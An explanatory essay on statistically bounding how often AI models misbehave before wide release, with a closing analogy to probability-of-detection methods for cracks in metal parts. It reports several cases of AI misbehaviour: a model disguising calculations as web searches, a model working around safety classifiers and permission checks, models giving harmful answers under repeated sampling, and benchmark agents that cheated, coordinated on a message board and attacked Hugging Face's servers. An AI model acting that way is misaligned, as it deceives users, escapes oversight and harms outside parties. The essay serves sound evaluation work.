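# Estimating how often an AI model will misbehave rarely, before it is released at scale

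## What rate is being estimated, and for whom it matters

Before developers release a language model, they test it for misbehaviour, such as giving out instructions for a weapon or deceiving the user about its own work. Many of these tests check whether anyone can get the model to misbehave at all. A separate question is how often it will misbehave once the public is using it. This misbehaviour rate is the fraction of conversations, or of some other stated unit of use, in which the model does a specified unwanted thing.

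Most serious misbehaviour is rare because developers work to make it rare. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, note that undesirable outputs are often common in freshly trained models, and that later training and guardrails make them improbable without eliminating them. They compare the problem to older ones in statistics, such as estimating the prevalence of a rare disease, the accident rate of airliners and the frequency of faults in mass production.

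Low rates matter because use at scale can turn low-probability events into "eventual certainties" (*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, 2026). The expected number of failures equals the failure rate multiplied by the deployment volume, which is the number of conversations or queries the released model will handle in a stated period. A model that misbehaves once in a million conversations and handles 100 million conversations a day will fail about 100 times a day, but a pre-release test of 100,000 conversations would have about a 90% chance of finding no failures. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports about 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025, so something ChatGPT did once in a million messages would have happened about 2,500 times a day.

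### What a tester has to specify

To define a misbehaviour rate, a tester has to specify the behaviour, the grader (the person or model that decides whether a response counts as the misbehaviour), the distribution of inputs, and the unit of counting. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) formally defines the quantity to estimate as the probability that C(M(x)) = 1, where M is the model, x is an input drawn at random from a distribution D, and C is a yes-or-no property that equals 1 when an output counts as the behaviour.

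*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI, gives a fully specified example. It reports rates for 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT traffic, including "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser tool as a calculator and presents this to the user as a search. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, judged the final assistant turn of each conversation, using a prompt that the researchers had fixed in advance. The conversations came from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and excluded temporary chats, business accounts, API traffic and anything with a file attached. After release, GPT-5.4 Thinking showed calculator hacking in 35.2 of every 100,000 such turns, or about one in 2,800.

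Changing any of the four changes the rate. The researchers warn that their rates come from a fixed measuring procedure, which they have validated but which may be imperfect. A grader that missed half of all real cases, for example, would halve the reported rate. The filters also matter. The rate of 35.2 per 100,000 is for ordinary chat and can't be applied to companies that build the model into their own software. Where the grader gives a score, the tester has to choose a cutoff, and a stricter cutoff gives a lower rate for the same model.

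Rates are easy to misread when they are counted in different units. OpenAI, in a post on ChatGPT's handling of sensitive conversations, estimated that possible signs of psychosis or mania appear in 0.01% of messages but in 0.07% of the users active in a given week. These figures describe the users' condition rather than misbehaviour by the model, but they show that one phenomenon can yield two rates a factor of seven apart. Developers also use different units for misbehaviour. Anthropic reported that its model Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, among other things, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, where a completion is a single model output. OpenAI, in its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, counted flags over more than 54,000 simulated tasks for its coding agent. An agent works through a task in many steps, so one task can contain many completions.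 If each completion had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of misbehaviour, a task of 100 completions would go wrong about 1% of the time. A reader who compares a rate per completion with a rate per task without converting can therefore be off by a factor of 100.

### Rare inputs and rare outputs

A model can have a low rate of misbehavior for two reasons. It may misbehave reliably on inputs that users seldom send, or occasionally on inputs that users send often. A model can misbehave on an input only occasionally because its answers usually involve chance. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software picks one according to those probabilities, so the same question can get a different answer each time.

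The elicitation probability separates the two cases. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the probability that an output sampled from one fixed query shows the behaviour. The misbehaviour rate per query is the average of the elicitation probability over the distribution of inputs. If the software always picks the most probable token, a setting known as greedy decoding or temperature 0, the model gives the same answer to a query every time, so every elicitation probability is either 0 or 1. Wu and Hilton work in this setting, where a behaviour is rare only because few inputs trigger it. They fed small models random strings, such as hexadecimal characters or fragments of code, and asked how often the model would output one particular token. They chose tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They could establish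 these probabilities only by running each model on more than four billion random inputs.

Two invented models make the difference plain. Both fail on average once in a million queries.

- The *trigger model* fails every time on one query in a million and never on any other.
- The *slip model* has the same elicitation probability, one in a million, on every query.

Suppose a tester takes 1,000 queries from ordinary use and has each model answer every one 10,000 times, for a total of 10 million rollouts (complete responses) per model. The slip model will fail about 10 times, with about a 1 in 22,000 chance of no failures. The trigger model will almost certainly show no failures, because the chance that the 1,000 queries include a trigger is only about 1 in 1,000, and repeating the queries doesn't raise that chance. If they do include one, the tester will see 10,000 failures and overestimate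 the rate by a factor of 1,000. If the tester instead used the 10 million rollouts on 10 million different queries, each model would fail about 10 times. The tester could then tell the models apart by repeating the queries that failed, since the trigger model would fail on them again and the slip model almost never would.

Whether a real model misbehaves can depend on both the wording of the input and chance. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used another model to reword harmful requests without trying to trick the model being tested. They estimated that the question "What is the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes?" had a 0.02% chance of eliciting a harmful answer from Qwen2.5-7B. The worst of 25 rewordings, which asked how one could most potently spread xenophobic beliefs, had a 45% chance. Wording can therefore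 matter far more than chance variation between answers, and resampling one wording many times measures the risk for that wording only.

### Repeated sampling in tested models

Angell and colleagues studied how common low but real elicitation probabilities are in models trained to refuse. They gave five openly available models 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public set of such questions, without adding a jailbreak (a prompt built to get around a model's training). Each model answered every request once with greedy decoding and then 10,000 times with random sampling at temperature 1. A judge model scored each answer on a five-step scale from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted scores of 0.75 or more as harmful.

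| Model | Requests answered harmfully, one greedy answer | Requests answered harmfully at least once in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to about five of the 313 requests at the first attempt and to roughly 230 eventually. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe when judged on one greedy answer per request, but they differ by ten percentage points after 10,000 samples.

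These percentages are shares of requests that are all harmful by design, so 74.0% is not the rate at which Llama-3.1-8B misbehaves in ordinary use. A request enters the right-hand column if just one of its 10,000 answers is judged harmful, so even rare errors by the judge could inflate the figures. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would, by itself, put about 63% of requests in that column. But only 17.9% of Olmo-3-7B's requests were flagged, so if the judge erred at the same rate on all answers, that rate could be at most about 2 in 100,000, which is too low to produce 74.0%. The judge may err more often on one model's style of answer than on another's. Even so, the main finding looks sound, that for many requests a model refuses when asked once, the probability of a harmful answer is small but above zero.

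### Average, worst query, at least one failure

People who ask how often a model will misbehave may want any of three numbers.

The rate defined above is an average. Multiplying it by volume gives the expected number of failures, even if the failures come in clusters.

Jones and colleagues define the worst-query risk as the highest elicitation probability among the n queries that users will send. It depends on n because a larger deployment will include stranger queries. They forecast its growth from small tests.

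The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of n queries once. If query i has elicitation probability p_i, the chance that it causes no failure is 1 − p_i. Multiplying these over all the queries gives the chance of no failure anywhere, and so

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) … (1 − p_n).

When every p_i has the same small value p, the chance of at least one failure in n queries is close to 1 − e^(−np). At a rate of one in a million and a volume of a million queries, the expected number of failures is 1 and the chance of at least one is about 63%. In a footnote, Angell and colleagues treat the expected count of 1 as the probability. This makes little difference when the expected count is far below 1, because the two numbers nearly coincide, but it misleads when the count is near 1. At the same rate, the chance is 95% for three million queries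 and nearly certain for 100 million.

For the two invented models and a deployment of one million queries, the numbers come out as follows.

| Quantity | Trigger model | Slip model |
|---|---|---|
| Average rate | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| Worst query's elicitation probability | 1 if a trigger is among the queries (63% chance), otherwise 0 | 1 in a million |
| Chance of at least one failure | 63% | 63% |

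They differ only in the middle row. The formula takes the queries as given and assumes that the answers to them are independent. But real queries do not arrive independently. A phrase that spreads on social media can put a trigger into thousands of queries in one afternoon. The trigger model would then fail thousands of times on one day and not at all for weeks, with the same long-run average.

### Which harms call for which number

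The average rate suits harms that add up. If a model flatters its users, invents facts or passes off a calculation as a web search, each case does a little damage, and halving the rate roughly halves the total harm. This rate matters to users as a group and to the developer, who has to decide whether a new model is better or worse than the one it replaces. Williams and colleagues built their method for that decision, and they check whether it predicts the direction of change as well as the size.

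For deliberate misuse, the relevant rate is the one for the worst query, because an attacker looks for wording that works and repeats it. A query that elicits a harmful answer 1 time in 10,000 barely affects the average over all traffic, but someone who sends it 10,000 times has a 63% chance of getting that answer at least once. This is the practical implication of Angell and colleagues' table, and it makes a single refusal weak evidence that the model will keep refusing a determined user.

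For the most serious harms, the relevant number is the aggregate risk over the whole life of the deployment, since even one failure can be catastrophic, as Jones and colleagues say of high-stakes risks. Their running example is a request for instructions to make chlorine gas. It is doubtful that one success there would be a catastrophe, and that depends on what the person could have found elsewhere and what he does next. The case is much stronger for instructions for a dangerous pathogen. With agents, the risk also matters to the people whose systems the agent touches, who may never have used the model.

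OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) likewise recommends replaying realistic conversations for the range of problems users will commonly meet, and using targeted evaluations for rare, severe risks. OpenAI does not expect the replay method, as run in its experiments, to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. At 2.5 billion messages a day, a behaviour at that limit would occur 12,500 times daily. This matters little for mild faults, but for harms where one occurrence is too many, testers need assurance about far lower rates. They will nearly always have seen zero failures, so an estimate of the rate is of little use to them. They need an upper bound, which is the highest rate still compatible with seeing no failures.

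## How small a rate a given number of tests can reveal

Suppose a model has misbehaviour rate p. A tester draws n queries at random from the inputs that the model will meet in use, has the model answer each one once, and has a grader that makes no mistakes. If the tests are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the chances in another, the model gets through all n of them without failing with probability (1 − p)^n, by the same multiplication as for the aggregate risk, and so

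chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

The detection limit at 95% is the value of p for which n tests have a 95% chance of showing at least one failure, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so np is about 3 and the detection limit is about 3/n. Equivalently, a tester who wants a 95% chance of catching a failure that occurs at rate p needs about 3/p tests. The approximation is good even for fairly common failures. At a rate of 1%, it gives 300 tests, and the exact number is 299. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses the exact number for public benchmarks of harmful requests.

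### The rule of three

The detection limit describes a test before it is run. After a test with no failures, the tester wants to know which failure rates are still plausible. The usual method is to rule out every rate that would have made zero failures less than 5% likely. The highest remaining rate satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. The detection limit satisfies the same equation, so the 95% upper bound after zero failures is also about 3/n.

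Statisticians call this the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand published it for medical readers in 1983. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to use it when reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. Eypasch and colleagues give the rule for more than 30 patients, but it is close even at 30, where it gives 10% and the exact bound is 9.5%.

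"95% confidence" is a property of the method. If a tester applies the method to many models, it will give a bound below the true rate at most 5% of the time. The chance that a particular model's true rate is below its bound isn't necessarily 95%, because it also depends on what the tester had reason to believe beforehand, for instance from earlier models of the same family.

The table below gives the bound for clean tests of different sizes, and the number of failures a day it would still allow at 100 million conversations a day.

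| Tests, no failures | 95% upper bound | About one in | Failures a day still compatible with the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 330 | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,300 | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 33,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 330,000 | 300 |
| 10 million | 0.00003% | 3.3 million | 30 |

To bring the last column down to one failure a day, the tester would need 300 million tests without a failure, equal to three days of traffic. In general, bounding the expected number of failures at one takes about three times as many such tests as the deployment will have conversations. Plain sampling can't provide that many tests before release when a harm must not happen even once in the life of a product.

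A good model can also fail such a test. Suppose a developer will release a model only if a million tests produce no failures. A model with a failure rate of 3 in a million has a 5% chance of passing, as intended. But a model with a rate of 1 in a million, three times lower than the developer requires, has only a 37% chance. To pass 95% of the time, a model needs a rate of about 1 in 20 million, nearly 60 times below the bound that the test establishes.

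### Bounds after one or two failures

If the model fails once in n tests, the upper bound on its failure rate p is the rate at which one failure or none would be 5% likely. If x = np is the expected number of failures, the chance of no failures is about e^(−x) and the chance of exactly one is about x × e^(−x). These add up to 0.05 when x is about 4.7, so the upper bound is about 4.7/n. For two failures, the tester adds the chance of exactly two, x²/2 × e^(−x), and the upper bound rises to about 6.3/n. With a million tests, the upper bound is therefore about 4.7 in a million after one failure and 6.3 in a million after two.

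These are the large-sample values of a standard method, the Clopper–Pearson interval, which works for any count. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to answers sampled from a language model and points out that the interval's lower limit stays at zero until the model fails, which can take an enormous number of samples if the behaviour is rare. A test with no failures therefore can't distinguish a model that misbehaves once in a billion conversations from one that never does. The paper uses a two-sided version of the interval, which splits the 5% between the upper and lower limits and so raises the upper limit after zero failures from 3/n to about 3.7/n. Two testers with the same result can therefore publish upper limits that differ by about a quarter if one uses the one-sided version and the other the two-sided.

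Adding tests after a failure to recover the original bound makes a bad model more likely to pass. After one failure, it takes about 1.58 million tests to reach the bound that a million clean tests would have given. If a tester responds to one failure in the first million tests by running 580,000 more, and passes the model if there are no further failures, the model has two chances to pass. A model with a true rate of 3 in a million would then pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. The tester can avoid this by fixing the number of tests and the permitted number of failures in advance. If the developer retrains the model after a failure, the count has to start again, because the earlier tests were of a different model.

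### Two figures from OpenAI

OpenAI gives an example when describing the limits of replaying past conversations with a new model. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to turn up in a simulation of one million. The chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − (1 − 0.0000001)^1,000,000, or 9.5%. So in about nine cases out of ten, the developer would see nothing and release the model. At 100 million conversations a day, the failure would then occur about ten times daily. To have a 95% chance of seeing it before release, the developer would need to simulate 30 million conversations.

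Seeing a failure once takes far fewer tests than measuring its rate. The relative error in a measured rate is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of failures seen, so ten failures give an error of about a third, and a hundred give about a tenth. The rarest behaviour that OpenAI expects its method to measure occurs in 1 in 200,000 messages. At that rate, 600,000 messages give a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, but collecting ten cases takes two million messages on average.

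Williams and colleagues faced a harder version of the problem when they wanted to claim that GPT-5.4 Thinking had brought no new kind of misbehaviour beyond the 20 kinds they were already tracking. Before looking at the data, they publicly preregistered the claim that no new type of misaligned behaviour occurs in ChatGPT traffic at a rate of about 0.003% or more. They checked it on about 700,000 real conversations from two weeks in March 2026, after the release.

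For 700,000 conversations the 3/n limit would be 0.0004%, about a seventh of their threshold. Their threshold is higher because of two cautious choices, which they explain in an appendix. First, they assumed only that their audit would notice any type of misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times, not that it would notice a single odd conversation among 700,000. To have a 95% chance of appearing ten or more times, a behaviour has to be common enough to produce 15.7 cases on average, instead of 3. Second, they allowed for as many as ten new types at once. If each type had a 5% chance of being missed, the chance of missing at least one could be far higher than 5%, so they divided the 5% by ten and allowed each type at most a 0.5% chance of being missed. That raises the average from 15.7 cases to 20, a rate of 0.00286%, or about one in 35,000 conversations.

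The result is almost the same as the 3/n limit for a test of 100,000 conversations. The match is a coincidence, but it is a fair measure of how much of the sample's nominal power was lost to the extra caution, about six-sevenths. The audit found no new type, which the researchers describe as consistent with their hypothesis. The claim depends on the assumption that the audit misses nothing that appears ten times. Their evidence for this is a retrospective demonstration that the audit would have caught one behaviour, calculator hacking. GPT-5.4 Thinking did that at about 12 times the threshold rate, so the case doesn't test how sensitive the audit is near the threshold.

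### Tests that fail together

All of these figures assume independent tests. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, call the rule of three very accurate for large n and also state it for independent trials. Tests of language models are not independent when testers sample one query many times, write fifty variations on one scenario, or run many agents in one environment.

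The standard correction works with clusters, which are groups of tests that share something. If n tests come in clusters of m, and r is the correlation between two results in the same cluster (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they always agree), then the tests are worth only

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent ones. The denominator comes from the variance of the number of failures in a cluster. With independent tests this is just m times the variance of a single test. Correlation adds r times that variance for every ordered pair of tests in the cluster, and there are m(m − 1) such pairs. The total is therefore larger by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r.

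Suppose a million tests consist of 10,000 queries with 100 answers each, and the correlation r is 0.5. The denominator is then 50.5, so the million tests count as about 20,000 independent ones. If none of them fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1.5 in 10,000 instead of 3 in a million. The trigger model and the slip model, which failed at the same average rate for different reasons, are the two extremes of correlation. If a tester samples 1,000 queries 10,000 times each, all 10 million answers count for the slip model, where r = 0, but they count as only 1,000 for the trigger model, where r = 1.

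A correlation of 0.5 can arise in more than one way, and the cause affects how much a test that finds no failures can show. Suppose the model fails half the time on a few bad queries and never on any others. Sampling a bad query 100 times will almost certainly reveal it, but the tester has only 10,000 chances of picking one. The share of queries that are bad is twice the failure rate, so the million tests are equivalent to 20,000 independent ones, as the formula gives. Now suppose that half of the failures come from queries that always trigger them and the other half occur at random across all queries. The correlation is again about 0.5, but the random failures are easy to catch, and the million tests have the same chance of finding at least one failure as about 505,000 independent ones. For rare failures, the formula is close to the worst case for a given r, so it is a safe choice.

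When a test finds no failures, the tester has none to compare and so can't estimate r. They have to either borrow a value from a more common behaviour or assume the worst case, r = 1, which means counting clusters instead of answers.

*The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested whether models refuse the same request consistently when the random seed and temperature change. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer matched the majority verdict of 20 answers to the same prompt 92.5% of the time, so most repeats add little. This figure isn't an estimate of r, because agreement would also be high if the model refused nearly every prompt nearly every time. The paper recommends at least three samples per prompt, which makes sense for classifying each prompt correctly. To bound an average rate over all queries, a tester does better to use the same number of samples on new queries.

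Developers' published results have the same problem. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) audited selected reports of zero or near-zero outcomes. The OpenAI result came from repeated rollouts on one task. Anthropic's was a count of challenge tasks scored over 30 attempts, and Google's Gemini report counted a challenge as solved if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded. The paper warns against treating such counts as independent trials. If a model solves none of 10 tasks in 30 attempts at each, treating the attempts as 300 independent trials gives an upper bound of 1% on its success rate. But if each task is either within the model's reach or not, there are only 10 trials, and the model may be able to solve as many as 26% of such tasks.

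Agents can also make each other fail. In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, intending to keep them isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, describes what happened, based on transcripts that OpenAI shared. An unintended flaw in the benchmark made many of the agents' tasks impossible, and these agents started looking for ways to cheat. They noticed that they could leave messages for each other in the system they all installed software from, and one of them set up a message board there. About 1,200 agents ended up using it. One agent then found a way to extract data from the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A second agent reproduced the method and posted it on the board, and about 700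 agents joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% took part.

These 700 failures are closer to one failure with 700 participants, so they don't determine the misbehaviour rate of such agents to within a few percent, as 700 independent failures would. Another launch of the same size might produce no attack if no agent sets up a board, or a larger one if the board appears earlier. Likewise, if 10,000 agents share one system and nothing goes wrong, the result is closer to one clean test of the whole system than to 10,000 clean tests of an agent, and the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after one clean test is 95%. Testing the agents one at a time would not have helped much either. An agent alone in a sandbox has no other agents to recruit it, so its failure rate there may be far below its rate in a group.

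### "No failures found" and bounds without inputs

People often read "no failures found" as a rate of zero. Eypasch and colleagues warned against the same habit in surgery, where a complication absent from a series of operations can still happen in the next one. In reports on AI models, rounding adds to the problem. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* points out that a reported 0% without the number of tests or a rounding rule doesn't establish that the count was zero. Four failures in 1,000 tests is a rate of 0.4%, which becomes 0% when rounded to the nearest whole percent. At 100 million conversations a day, a 0.4% rate would mean 400,000 failures daily.

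A test with no failures may reveal little about a low failure rate. Kaur, of APIsec Research Labs, asks how far such a clean result should shift someone's belief between two possible rates. A run on 520 prompts, the size of the public benchmark AdvBench, would come out clean 59% of the time if the true rate were one in 1,000, and 77% of the time if it were one in 2,000. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely should therefore lower the probability of the higher one only from 50% to about 44%. Even with 100,000 prompts, a clean run can halve the odds of a rate against half that rate only if the rate is above about 1.4 in 100,000. This comparison is demanding because two low rates that differ by a factor of two produce similar results. Kaur also finds that clean benchmarks are strong evidence against common failures. If the harm rate in question is 1%, a clean run on 520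 prompts is stronger evidence than a single observed failure would be.

Some calculations need a single nonzero figure even when testing found no failures. Williams and colleagues compare rates by dividing one by another, which doesn't work with zeros, so they add half a failure to every count and one to the number of tests. After 200,000 conversations without a failure, this gives a rough estimate of one in 400,000, a sixth of the upper bound of one in 67,000. Both figures are legitimate, but a developer who reports the estimate where readers expect the upper bound understates the risk sixfold.

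An upper bound can also mislead when someone quotes it without describing the inputs it came from. If a model gives no harmful answers on AdvBench, the bound is 0.57%, but it applies only to harmful requests like those in AdvBench, each answered once and judged by one scoring rule. It could be too high or too low for ordinary use. Ordinary users seldom send such requests, so harmful answers to them probably occur in far fewer than 0.57% of all conversations. But AdvBench contains no ordinary questions, so a model that deceives users about its own work in 5% of everyday conversations could still get a perfect score.

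The problem remains when the inputs come from real use, because use changes. Williams and colleagues advise readers to treat their forecasts as conditional on the traffic they sampled. In their weekly tracking, misbehaviour rates typically varied more during the life of one model than they changed from one model to the next, though updates to the models' standing instructions may explain part of this. A bound of 3 in a million from March's conversations holds for April only to the extent that users ask for the same things in the same proportions.

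## How inspectors of metal parts state the smallest flaw they can find

The upper bounds above assume that the grader never overlooks a failure. Inspectors of aircraft engines and spacecraft can miss cracks, so since the 1970s engineers have measured how often an inspection misses a crack of a given size. This kind of inspection is called nondestructive testing because it leaves the part usable. Inspectors may take an X-ray image (radiography), detect ultrasonic echoes, or spread a fluorescent liquid that seeps into cracks (penetrant testing). In eddy current testing, a coil induces small currents in the metal, and a crack disturbs them.

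The probability of detection (POD) is the chance that an inspection finds a flaw of a given size. The main American guide to measuring it is the Department of Defense's *Nondestructive Evaluation System Reliability Assessment* (MIL-HDBK-1823A, 2009). According to the handbook, a study should look for "the largest crack the system can miss", not the smallest it can find. An inspector who once found a tiny crack may miss another of the same size, or a larger one.

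An inspector could reach a POD of 100% by calling every part cracked, so a study also has to measure false calls, which are reports of a flaw where there is none. The handbook's ideal inspection finds every flaw above a critical size and ignores every harmless mark below it.

### Fitting a curve to hits and misses

Engineers start with test pieces that resemble the real part in material, shape and surface. They grow fatigue cracks in some of them by repeated loading and measure each crack independently. Inspectors then examine the pieces without knowing which ones are cracked. In penetrant testing, each crack counts as a hit if the inspector sees it and a miss otherwise. For this kind of study, the handbook recommends at least 60 flawed sites and at least three times as many unflawed ones. One test piece can hold several sites.

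Early analysts simply divided the number of hits by the number of cracks, which gave one figure for all sizes. Sorting the cracks into size bands helped only a little, because narrow bands held too few cracks and wide bands mixed easy cracks with hard ones. Analysts now fit a single curve to all the results. The standards body ASTM describes the procedure in ASTM's *Standard Practice for Probability of Detection Analysis for Hit/Miss Data* (2023). In its most familiar form, the logistic curve, the equation is

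ln(POD / (1 − POD)) = b0 + b1 × ln(a),

where a is the flaw size. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of detection. It can take any value, while the POD itself stays between 0 and 1. Software chooses the b0 and b1 that make the observed hits and misses most probable.

Suppose the fit gives b0 = 0 and b1 = 4, with sizes in millimetres. A 1 mm crack then has a POD of 50%. The POD is about 6% at 0.5 mm and 94% at 2 mm. The size at which the POD reaches 90% is called a90. The odds of detection at that size are 9 to 1, so 4 × ln(a90) = ln(9), and a90 is about 1.73 mm.

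This a90 is an estimate from a limited set of cracks, and it is about as likely to be too small as too large. Engineers therefore use a90/95, the upper confidence bound on a90. They can be 95% confident that inspectors find at least 90% of flaws of that size. If the study in the example had used 60 cracks with sizes spaced evenly from 0.3 to 3 mm, a90/95 would typically be near 2.2 mm. With 120 cracks, it would be closer to 2.0 mm.

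The 95% in a90/95 is how often the estimation method gives a correct bound, as it is for the upper bound on a misbehaviour rate. ASTM cautions that an inspector who can detect a flaw of one size with a given probability won't necessarily find a larger one. An inspector may still miss one in ten cracks at the a90/95 size.

The sizes of the cracks matter as much as their number. Cracks that everyone finds, or that everyone misses, give little information about where the curve rises. If an inspector misses every crack below 1 mm and finds every crack above it, the fit fails because the data set no limit on how steep the curve can be. The fit also fails if the inspector finds every crack. Fitting a POD curve therefore requires some misses, and a test without any can give only a bound.

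Inspecting the same cracks again doesn't make up for having too few of them. The Department of Defense handbook explains this with a barrel of red and green apples. If five inspectors look at one apple and agree that it is red, they know no more about the share of red apples in the barrel than one inspector would. Likewise, resampling one query doesn't help find triggers among other queries.

Pooling results from different parts can also mislead. In one of the handbook's examples, combined data from four engine disks give an a90/95 of 132 thousandths of an inch (about 3.4 mm), but the average curve behind this figure doesn't describe any of the four disks.

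### Using the strength of the signal

Eddy current and ultrasonic instruments give a measured signal, which contains more information than a hit or a miss. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Probability of Detection Analysis for â Versus a Data* (2021) covers this case, where â ("a-hat") is the signal from a flaw of size a. The analyst fits a straight line, often

â = β0 + β1 × ln(a),

and measures the scatter of the signals around it as a standard deviation, τ. An engineer then sets a decision threshold, and the inspector reports a flaw whenever the signal is above it. The POD for size a is the probability that a flaw of that size gives a signal above the threshold:

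POD(a) = Φ((β0 + β1 × ln(a) − threshold) / τ),

where Φ is the cumulative probability of the normal distribution. If a flaw's expected signal equals the threshold, the inspector finds it half the time. To reach a POD of 90%, the expected signal has to be 1.28 τ above the threshold.

Suppose β0 = 200, β1 = 150 and τ = 50, and noise from unflawed metal has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 40. Two thresholds then compare as follows.

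| Decision threshold | a50 | a90 | False-call rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.00 mm | 1.53 mm | 0.6% |
| 150 | 0.72 mm | 1.10 mm | 10.6% |

Lowering the threshold reduces a90 by more than a quarter but makes false calls 17 times as common. NTIAC's *A Technology Assessment of Probability of Detection (POD) for Nondestructive Evaluation (NDE)* (2001), from a US defence information centre, describes this trade-off and notes that a procedure with many false calls can still be a useful first screen if a second, cheap procedure identifies them. If each false call means taking an engine apart, the higher threshold may be better.

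Because the signals carry more information, the Department of Defense recommends at least 40 flawed sites for this kind of study instead of 60. The smaller number is enough only if the signals follow the fitted line, with scatter that is normally distributed and about the same at every flaw size. The handbook warns that software may still draw a curve when these assumptions are false, and that the curve will then be wrong.

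The handbook's standard for false calls is less demanding. Its minimum is 100 independent opportunities for a false call when the rate has to be below 1%, and 1,000 when it has to be below 0.1%. By the rule of three, 100 opportunities without a false call give a 95% upper bound of about 3%, which is still above the 1% limit. ASTM's hit/miss practice requires analysts to report the false-call rate at 50%, 90% and 95% confidence, which shows how uncertain the estimate is.

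### The 29-out-of-29 test

If only one flaw size matters, engineers do not need the curve. In the point estimate method, often called "29 out of 29", an inspector examines 29 flaws of the same nominal size, mixed with unflawed specimens, and passes only if he finds all 29. If his true POD were 90%, he would pass with probability 0.9^29, or about 0.047, and if it were lower, he would be less likely to pass. Passing therefore shows a POD of at least 90% with 95% confidence. With 28 flaws the probability would be 0.052, just above the 0.05 that 95% confidence allows.

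This is the zero-failure calculation again, with missed flaws in place of misbehaviour. A POD of 90% is a miss rate of 10%, so the rule of three gives 3/0.1 = 30 trials, close to the exact 29. The number of trials needed rises quickly as the required POD increases.

| POD to show with 95% confidence | Flaws to find without a miss |
|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |

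Someone has to grow and measure a physical crack for each of these flaws, so demonstrating a POD of 99.9% is rarely practical. Like a clean test of a model, the 29-flaw test also fails many good candidates. An inspector whose true POD is 95% finds all 29 flaws only 23% of the time. A rule that allowed one miss would need 46 flaws to show the same 90%.

A pass applies to the flaw size tested, and to larger flaws only if detection gets easier with size. The inspector might have done as well with much smaller flaws, but the test doesn't measure that. ASTM treats the method as separate from its own hit/miss practice because the method gives no relationship between probability of detection and flaw size.

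### Demonstrations with fewer than 29 flaws

Because even 29 flaws can be hard to produce, NASA engineers developed a method for smaller sets. *Guidebook for Limited Sample Probability of Detection (LS-POD) Demonstration* (Koshti, Parker and colleagues, 2021) describes it. The method works only for instruments that give a signal, and only for one target flaw size. The guidebook has tables for 10 to 30 flaws and for 40 to 60 measurements of unflawed metal.

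The analyst calculates two limits, each with 95% confidence. The flaw limit, calculated from the flaw signals, is a level that at least 90% of such signals exceed. The noise limit, calculated from the unflawed metal, is a level that at most 1% of the noise exceeds. The decision threshold has to lie between the two. If the noise limit is above the flaw limit, no threshold meets both requirements.

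The first level is the mean flaw signal minus a multiple of the standard deviation. For normally distributed signals, the standard multiple is about 2.36 with ten flaws and 1.78 with thirty, so with fewer flaws the signals have to be further above the noise. If inspectors recorded only hits and misses, ten hits in ten tries would show a POD of only 74%.

The improvement from 74% to 90% comes from assuming a shape for the distribution of signals. Whether the POD reaches 90% depends on the weakest tenth of the signals, and ten measurements include about one of those. Koshti and colleagues require analysts to check the assumed shape, and to check that the signal increases with flaw size and hasn't reached the instrument's maximum. In 2021 NASA's standard did not yet include the method, so each use needed approval from the responsible technical authority.

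### From detectable size to inspection interval

Engineers use the detectable size as the starting flaw size for crack-growth calculations in a design approach called damage tolerance. As NTIAC describes it, they assume that every critical location has a flaw and show that a flaw of the assumed size will not grow large enough to cause failure in service. The approach depends on inspectors finding and removing every larger flaw before the part enters or re-enters service.

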